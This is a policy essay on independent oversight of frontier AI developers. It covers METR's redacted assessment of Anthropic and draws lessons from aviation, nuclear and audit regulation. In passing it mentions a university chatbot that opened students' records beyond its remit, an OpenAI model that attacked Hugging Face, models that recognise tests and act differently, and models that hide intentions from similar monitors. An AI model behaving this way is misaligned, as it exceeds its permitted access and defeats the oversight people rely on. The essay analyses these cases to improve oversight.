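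METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the extra speed. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can change its training method without increasing its computing power any faster. Nor does Anthropic's continued fast progress prove that AI is sustaining it, since OpenAI's models also kept improving at their new pace after 2024. METR may have seen evidence that settles the question, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

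### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two, but its private central estimate was only just below two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic also disclosed in the public report that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's products and internal systems.

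The public wording accurately summarized the company's best guess, but it would have been just as accurate if that guess had been 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold at two. By Cotra's account, the company reaches it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than, say, more computing power. In its review of the August report, METR found that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk and that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early-warning threshold is only useful if a company crosses it while the risk is still low.

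Cotra goes further and reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's reading is reasonable but not certain. METR compared the past year with the average pace since March 2024, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace, and a faster baseline would give a smaller multiple. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can be sure whether the company is above or below 2, and the public evidence doesn't support a claim much stronger than METR's "plausible".

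### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. METR reported that most of its best evidence was missing, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

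Public benchmark scores show that Anthropic's models began to improve faster in late 2025, but readers can't check why. They also can't check METR's conclusion, as Lorica reports it, that no obvious bottlenecks will stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding in the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis behind it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

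Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the missing details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the company's cofounder and responsible scaling officer, gave the same reason and a commercial one, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it.

The safety reason is serious, but the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. Another organisation with access to the full text could at least check whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

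A second reading of the redacted evidence would be useful because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. In September, Cotra warned that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment". Six weeks later, when she argued that AI was dramatically accelerating research, she had to rely on the judgement of colleagues whose reasons she couldn't read.

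How much a company removes seems to depend more on what the evaluators saw than on the company's formal powers. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of the same August report, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing, and METR's conclusions stayed the same. But that review relied on a single internal document. With access to training data and forecasts, METR could reach stronger conclusions but publish less of the evidence for them. If this pattern holds, the public will learn more about the results from embedded evaluators but will have to take more of the reasons for them on trust.

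A company can also limit an assessment by narrowing the questions it covers. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split may have been reasonable, but the assessment provides no evidence that it was.

METR disclosed its own possible conflicts of interest. It took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

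## Independent watchers in aviation and nuclear power

METR can study a frontier developer only as long as the developer agrees. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to deal with this problem, and some of their watchers have a legal right of access. People often look to these two industries for a model for AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Qualified third parties would have to test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

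### Near misses and the people who report them

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) notes that the United pilots had told their company, but that there was no system for warning other airlines. AOPA, an American pilots' association, reports that United had also told the FAA, which did not know what to do with the information.

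The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots had little reason to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Their union said that the reports could not go to the FAA and suggested NASA, which had no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976, as the union had proposed. NASA collects the reports, while the FAA pays for the system and grants immunity.

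NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system handles reports. Two analysts read each report within five working days and may telephone the reporter with questions. They send the reporter the name strip from the form as proof of filing, and later destroy the original report. If the report describes a hazard, they send an alert without identifying details to an organisation that can fix it.

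The immunity is limited. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot did so inadvertently, has had no violation in the past five years, and filed the report within ten days. Accidents, crimes and incompetence don't qualify. A separate regulation, which NASA (2016) quotes, bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes.

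By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and NASA had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Many of the fixes prompted by these alerts are mundane. For example, after one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots might miss in bad weather.

The system cannot fix the problems reported to it, and the number of reports is a poor measure of danger. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about drawing statistical conclusions only from how often a problem is reported. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A rise could equally mean that flying has become more dangerous or that crews are more willing to report problems.

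Near misses in AI are rarely recorded. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a university chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions but began opening students' personal records. The engineers found this in the access logs and fixed it as they would any bug, without making an official record. August, an AI auditor, says most organisations she visits keep no record of such events. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have covered this one, because it did no harm. Yet she writes that by late September OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

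A reporting system for AI could copy the separation between NASA and the FAA, but it would need stronger protection for the people who report. Pilots feared the regulator, so the regulator could get them to report openly by promising not to punish them. An AI engineer has more to fear from an employer, and a waiver like the FAA's doesn't stop an employer from retaliating. Anonymity is also harder to preserve. ASRS received about 8,800 reports a month in 2023, so a single pilot rarely stands out, but perhaps only a few dozen people know how an unreleased AI model behaved in a particular test, and their manager could probably guess who had reported it.

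### A board that can only recommend

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress set it up in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, then made it fully separate in 1974, because an accident may expose the department's own failures. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them.

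The board can recommend a change but cannot order one. Recipients must reply formally and explain what they will or won't do, according to the FAA, which has a database of these exchanges. The statute, published by GovInfo, also requires them to give reasons for any refusal and makes the correspondence public.

The NTSB has brought about a great deal of change, more than one might expect from a body that cannot compel anyone. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), it has issued more than 15,700 recommendations, and recipients have carried out 82 per cent of the roughly 13,000 it has closed. That figure excludes recommendations that are still open, and the board may avoid recommending things it knows nobody will accept. The record in aviation was also worse in 2025, when the board's aviation office closed 17 recommendations as acceptably handled and 8 as not. METR can also publish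 recommendations, but it cannot make a developer answer them.

The collision over Washington on 29 January 2025 shows where this arrangement fails. An army helicopter collided with an airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Homendy (2026), who chairs the NTSB, set out the investigators' findings in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

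There had been many warnings. Airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport in less than five years. Automated data showed that helicopters and airplanes came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month. Most of those encounters were probably harmless, but on two of the helicopter routes the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other between five and six times a month. Another FAA system, designed to flag risky events, produced 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. The FAA's reviewers, who looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near midair collision.

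Controllers in the airport's tower had also seen the danger. After a near miss in 2013, they proposed moving or removing the helicopter route that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying along the riverbank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing airplane. The proposal was not adopted, and controllers recalled getting no explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

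In March 2025 the NTSB urgently recommended closing that stretch of the route when aircraft were using the runway. Within days the FAA removed it from the charts entirely. An outside body with evidence and public standing achieved in days what the controllers had failed to achieve in more than a decade, but the deaths of 67 people had added to the pressure to act.

The board had less success before the accident. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, it urged the FAA to require air tours in busy areas to carry cockpit equipment that shows the position of nearby traffic. The FAA declined in November 2024. That rule would not have covered the airliner over Washington, but in a simulation, similar equipment would have warned its crew 59 seconds before impact instead of about 20. The board then asked for a much wider requirement. According to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress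 to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*, the Senate passed one bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026 that Homendy criticised for falling short.

The more useful lesson for AI is that a monitor needs a clear standard for judging its data. The FAA had the data, and more access would not have helped it much. But it had no objective definition of "too close", so each reviewer decided separately whether an event mattered. The NTSB now wants such a definition and a public database of close encounters. An AI referee could define near misses in advance, such as an agent using a password without permission, and count every case whether or not it did harm.

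The control tower also had an alarm, and it worked. The controller responded about six seconds after it sounded, with about 20 seconds left before the collision. But in the previous half hour it had been audible during 18 of his radio transmissions, and researchers have estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are a nuisance. The controller couldn't tell from the alarm how serious the conflict was. OpenAI now gives staff 30 minutes to establish that its most severe alerts are false, which will work only if those alerts are rare enough that staff keep taking them seriously.

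### When a company's staff act for the regulator

Since 2009 the FAA has authorised a unit of Boeing employees to do much of the work of checking new airliners. They approve designs on the government's behalf, but Boeing pays and promotes them.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered the software more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 passengers and crew.

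The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the poor oversight to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists pressure to keep up production and a culture of concealment among the main factors. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, so readers might suspect them of being too hard on a regulator under a Republican president.

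But in 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reached similar conclusions about the oversight. It found that Boeing's process did not ensure that the employees acting for the FAA were independent enough, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. So even a regulator with its own engineers and full legal authority can fail if it doesn't understand what the company has built.

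Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House investigators took this as proof that the system was broken, since an airplane model that complied with the rules had crashed twice. An AI developer could likewise pass an audit against a weak standard and still be unsafe.

Boeing later reorganised the unit, but the conflict of interest remained. Drawing on more than 250 interviews, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) concluded that managers had fewer opportunities to retaliate against employees who did the FAA's work, but could still do so through salaries and the ranking that determines who is furloughed first.

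Ordinary inspection also missed things. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without four bolts. The NTSB held Boeing mainly responsible, but also found that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to deal with repeated faults in the same manufacturing process.

Amodei would let the government authorise private organisations to test AI models in its place. The testers would not be on the developer's payroll, which removes the most obvious problem at Boeing, but they would still depend on the developer to explain how its systems work. If the developer leaves out something important, as happened with MCAS, the testers may approve a model they don't understand.

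### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, usually at least two per site. These resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch the control room, follow repairs and read the plant's records of faults. Federal rules require the owner to give them free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

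Like resident inspectors at nuclear plants, embedded AI evaluators work on site, but they have much weaker rights because the developer can limit what they see or end the arrangement. A resident inspector who finds a violation can also report it to an agency that can fine the owner or shut down the reactor.

The NRC limits inspectors to seven years at one site, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. It also restricts their financial interests in the industry. But the time limit forces out inspectors who have learned a plant's peculiarities, and their replacements have to start again. The NRC has lengthened the limit over the years, which suggests that it takes this loss of knowledge seriously. Seven years would be a very long time at an AI company. An evaluator there might need to move after one or two, since close working friendships can form long before the seventh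 year.

Inspectors can be on site and still not understand what they see. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressure. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known about symptoms of the leak but had not recognised their significance. The NRC was also less suspicious because it considered the plant a good performer.

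The agency's power did not guarantee action either. In late 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant shut down by the end of the year for a crack inspection, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency did this largely to spare the owner financial harm. An AI referee might face the same pressure when a warning would delay a model worth billions of dollars, and it would have less authority than the NRC.

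### Ratings among peers

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

About every two years, an INPO team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants visits each site. The team watches people work, compares the plant with the industry's best practice and gives it a grade. The institute keeps the grades confidential, but the chief executives learn them at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more for insurance even if it has broken no rules.

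Confidentiality encourages plants to be frank and lets the reviewers criticise them bluntly. It also leaves the public with no way to tell whether the reviewers are too lenient. Performance improved after INPO began work. In 1980 the average American reactor shut down automatically and without warning about seven times a year, and by the end of the 1990s the rate was below one. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same period and every unplanned shutdown costs the owner money.

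INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter about its culture, and its two top executives soon left. Rees's account suggests that INPO's private criticism was effective partly because a regulator could act if it failed.

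AI developers have some of the same reasons to watch one another, since a catastrophe at one could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But they compete for the same customers and researchers, whereas American power companies of the 1980s mostly served separate territories and lost little by teaching one another how to run a reactor. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a US presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling and pointed to a similar obstacle, that oil companies guard their technology from rivals.

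An AI version could keep the private grade and its effect on insurance, but use staff from an independent body instead of competitors' employees. It would need insurers who cover enough of a developer's losses for the premium to matter, and graders who can tell a well-run developer from a badly run one, which is easier than predicting what a new model will do. The graders could check whether staff report problems, whether monitors are running, and whether managers fix what went wrong last time.

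### Counting what a state declares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping. Inspectors start with the amount of material at a site, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. They use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits.

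The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. But at a plant that handles 800 kilograms a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 8 kilograms. Inspectors could therefore find a bomb's worth missing when nobody had taken anything, or fail to detect a theft of that size.

Iraq defeated this system without falsifying the main accounts. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for weapons, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Routine visits covered declared material at agreed points. The agency could request special inspections elsewhere, but had not used that right to search for secret sites. Inspectors uncovered the size of the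 programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider access to Iraq.

An AI referee that tests only the models a developer submits is in much the same position as the nuclear inspectors in Iraq. The Hugging Face break-in showed this, although OpenAI was not hiding its internal model from inspectors as Iraq had hidden its programme.

The IAEA responded by looking for evidence that a country had left something out. It began to analyse dust for traces of undeclared nuclear work, and to use satellite images and intelligence from governments. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, which binds only the countries that accept it. Those countries must declare more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more locations at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice for buildings on a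 site where they are already working.

Better detection did not give the IAEA the power to stop a country from building nuclear weapons. In 1992 samples from North Korea suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of two waste sites, North Korea refused, and the agency reported it to the Security Council. Governments then had more than a decade to act, but did not use it well enough, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Proposals for an international AI agency often use the IAEA as their model. Such an agency would have the same weakness unless governments agreed beforehand how to respond to what it found.

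### What AI has in place of kilograms and crashes

Engineers broadly agree on how aircraft and reactors fail. Metal cracks, sensors stick, pumps stop and cooling water leaks, so an inspector can work through a list of known faults. The NTSB has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents, and ASRS has collected two million reports of smaller problems. AI researchers still disagree about whether some of the worst failures could happen, and the public record of serious AI incidents is short.

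Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of accidents that have hardly ever happened by breaking each accident into steps and using the failure rates of individual parts. If a pump fails once in a thousand times when needed, and its backup fails equally often and independently, both will fail together about once in a million times. The calculation goes wrong when one event, such as a flood, can disable both. AI safeguards would often share a weakness like this. If a model can hide its intentions from one monitor, it may well hide them from a second monitor built in a similar way, and a referee that multiplied the two failure rates would be far too confident.

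A reactor also behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present, while some AI models recognise tests and change what they do. The IAEA is a closer match here than the FAA because its inspectors have had to deal with people who deliberately conceal things. Aviation is a better guide to honest mistakes inside companies, and such mistakes seem to have caused most of the trouble in AI so far.

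AI changes faster than aviation or nuclear power. The NTSB took a year to complete its investigation of the Washington collision, and its recommendations will still apply to aircraft that fly for decades. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in a year. An AI referee therefore can't wait for a full investigation before it warns other developers, but it can publish early findings, as the NTSB did with its urgent recommendations.

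Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI to plutonium. A referee can count chips, measure electricity use and compare both with the training runs a company has declared. But 8 kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous today as it was in 1991, whereas researchers keep finding ways to build a more capable model with the same computing power. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore permit increasingly dangerous models each year.

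AI developers have one advantage over the aviation industry of the 1970s because they can log nearly everything an AI agent does. A referee therefore need not rely on people to report each near miss. It could track unauthorised actions per million agent sessions, the share of sessions that monitors cover, and the time between a serious alert and a human response. If everyone used the same definitions and someone outside the company looked at the results, these numbers would show whether a developer's control over its agents was getting better or worse, though not how likely a catastrophe is.

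## Who chooses and pays the referee

An auditor that a company chooses and pays can lose that company's business by reporting bad news. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from one client and expects to keep the client for five years, unless it reports a serious fault. Staying silent is worth $1 million. If outsiders have a 5 per cent chance of discovering the silence, the penalty has to exceed $20 million before honesty pays better. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery, anything over $5 million is enough. If someone other than the client picks the auditor and fixes the fee, silence earns the auditor nothing, and even a small penalty will do. (The figures are invented.)

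Audits can also become lenient without any auditor deciding to cheat. Companies move to auditors known for easy reports, strict auditors lose clients, and after a few years the lenient ones do most of the audits. This is usually hard to prove because outsiders rarely know what an honest audit would have found, but economists managed to measure it in India.

### A randomised trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factories hired and paid the auditors. Audit teams had to recertify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably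 not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to use private audit firms. They put 233 of these plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

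- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

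The researchers also had readings repeated at some plants under the old rules. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but 59 per cent were over it in the repeat readings. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

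The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen their auditor. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

Pollution fell too. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules had average readings 0.21 standard deviations lower than the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28 per cent. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of it, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The evidence on pollution is weaker than the evidence on honesty, because the fall in air pollution was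 too small to distinguish from chance, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings nearly halves the overall estimate.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers, and without random assignment, it still wants the client to hire it again. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers did not randomise that change. They estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the people doing the repeat visits might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

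The regulator's revised scheme of January 2015 cited the study and adopted its main changes, including random allocation of auditors, a fixed fee and rechecks, according to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat’s third-party environmental audit norms*. Software now assigns the auditors, and J-PAL says the plants pay a fixed price. The audited companies therefore pay again, but they can't choose the auditor or set the fee. An AI developer could probably pay for its own referee on the same terms without much harm.

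Copying the rest of the scheme would be harder. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. It could also rerun a hacking test on an AI model, but it would struggle to check a judgement that the model is not scheming. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier developer. Each new assessor would also spend weeks or months learning how the company works. For cases like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

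### Enron, credit ratings and breast implants

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client. In 2002 Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not. Companies also went on choosing and paying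 their auditors, so the reform made dishonest auditors more likely to be caught but left them much of their incentive to please clients.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages into securities paid credit-rating agencies to grade them, and could switch agencies if they disliked the grade. Many securities with top grades later failed. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of what went wrong. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side, so the agency apparently knew enough to do better. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed most where the first agency had the most business at stake.

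The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, which certified its quality system for years. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits, and PIP hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, by which time surgeons had put the company's implants into hundreds of thousands of women around the world. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that such certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the products, unless they had evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

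Koivula and Tlaie offer the German TÜV organisations as a model for AI. The first of them grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. But that association insured boilers as well as inspecting them. It stood to lose money when an inspector missed a fault, which gave it more reason to inspect carefully than a certifier that relies on fees.

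### The designs on offer for AI

The main designs for an AI referee differ in who chooses the assessor, who pays it and who checks its work.

| Design | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-funded nonprofit | The developer decides whether to admit it | Donors | Nobody with formal authority |
| Evaluator working for a fee | The developer | The developer | Mainly the evaluator itself |
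| Licensed verification organisation | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | The government body that grants licences |
| Industry standards body | A body that the developers set up | Probably the developers, through fees | A government agency in the original plan; nobody outside the industry in the later one |
| Pooled levy | An independent fund | All developers, in proportion to their spending | The fund |
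| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | The insurer's own losses, and insurance regulators |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators |
| Rival developers | The companies, by agreement | Probably the companies | Other rivals |

The auditors that companies pledged to hire under the White House accord fall into the second row, unless the government takes over the choice.

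### Donors and fees

METR has gone furthest in refusing company money. It takes no funding from AI companies and turns down donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its listed supporters include the Audacious Project, several large foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI office.

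AVERI's rules are looser. No donor provides most of its money, but its funders, according to Brundage, include several current and former employees of frontier developers, though no current executives, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that would benefit if audits became common. Five AI developers have also offered it free use of their models. These ties matter less for AVERI than they would for METR because AVERI mainly designs and promotes audits, but they would matter more if it began to judge individual companies.

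An evaluator that refuses money from AI companies can still receive it from their shareholders. METR has received grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. There is no sign that this has influenced METR's findings, but a strict funding policy would cover large shareholders as well as employees.

Donors may also push a referee towards alarm. METR's donors are often worried about AI, and they might give less if it kept finding little to worry about. METR has published reassuring findings, including its agreement that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, so this pressure doesn't seem to dominate its work. The larger weakness is that donations don't give a referee a right of access to developers. METR's need to stay on good terms with developers has already influenced what it publishes about them, even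 though they don't pay it. Koivula and Tlaie add that philanthropy is too unpredictable and too small to support outside assessment of the whole industry.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view and asks developers to pay a fair market rate. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules are sensible, but a ban on outcome-based pay doesn't remove the incentive to please the developer, because an evaluator that gets the same fee whatever it finds can still lose next year's contract.

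### Licensed auditors

Under another family of proposals, a government would specify the safety results it wants and license private "independent verification organisations" to certify developers that achieve them. Fathom, a think tank that also funds AVERI, has drafted model legislation. Its vice president, Shana Mansbach, told a panel in February that governments lack technical staff and can't keep up with AI (Digital Watch, *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, 2026). She expects competition among verifiers to improve their tests. A certificate would clarify a developer's legal duties, help it get insurance, and reassure customers, much as the UL safety mark does for electrical goods.

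Several legislatures have taken up the idea. Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five such organisations, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed ones. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the bill.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2026) objects that developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. He expects verifiers to compete by being lenient, as the credit rating agencies did. A government could withdraw the licences of lax verifiers, but it would need experts who could check their work, and governments' lack of such experts is part of the reason for the proposal.

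Weil also doubts the comparison with UL. The people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want the manufacturer to pay for serious tests. But much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who didn't buy it. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer for the OpenAI model that attacked it, so it could not have rewarded a safer developer through its purchases.

Weil's objection is strong, but it applies more to how verifiers are chosen than to licensing them. A government could keep licensing verifiers but assign them to developers at random for a fixed fee, as Gujarat does. It would still need some expertise to grant licences and check results, though less than to do the audits itself. In Mansbach's competition, verifiers would then have to compete for admission to the list instead of for clients.

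### From a supervised body to an unsupervised one

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees and overseen by the SEC. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous hacking, biological and "deception" abilities. Formal rules could follow once the tests had been shown to work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts this with Amodei's preference for a federal agency that would have the power to block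 releases from the start.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. They had wanted a federal supervisor, but a draft White House order to provide one did not win enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name and says it would set standards for testing and incident reports and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet said how it could penalize a member that broke the rules.

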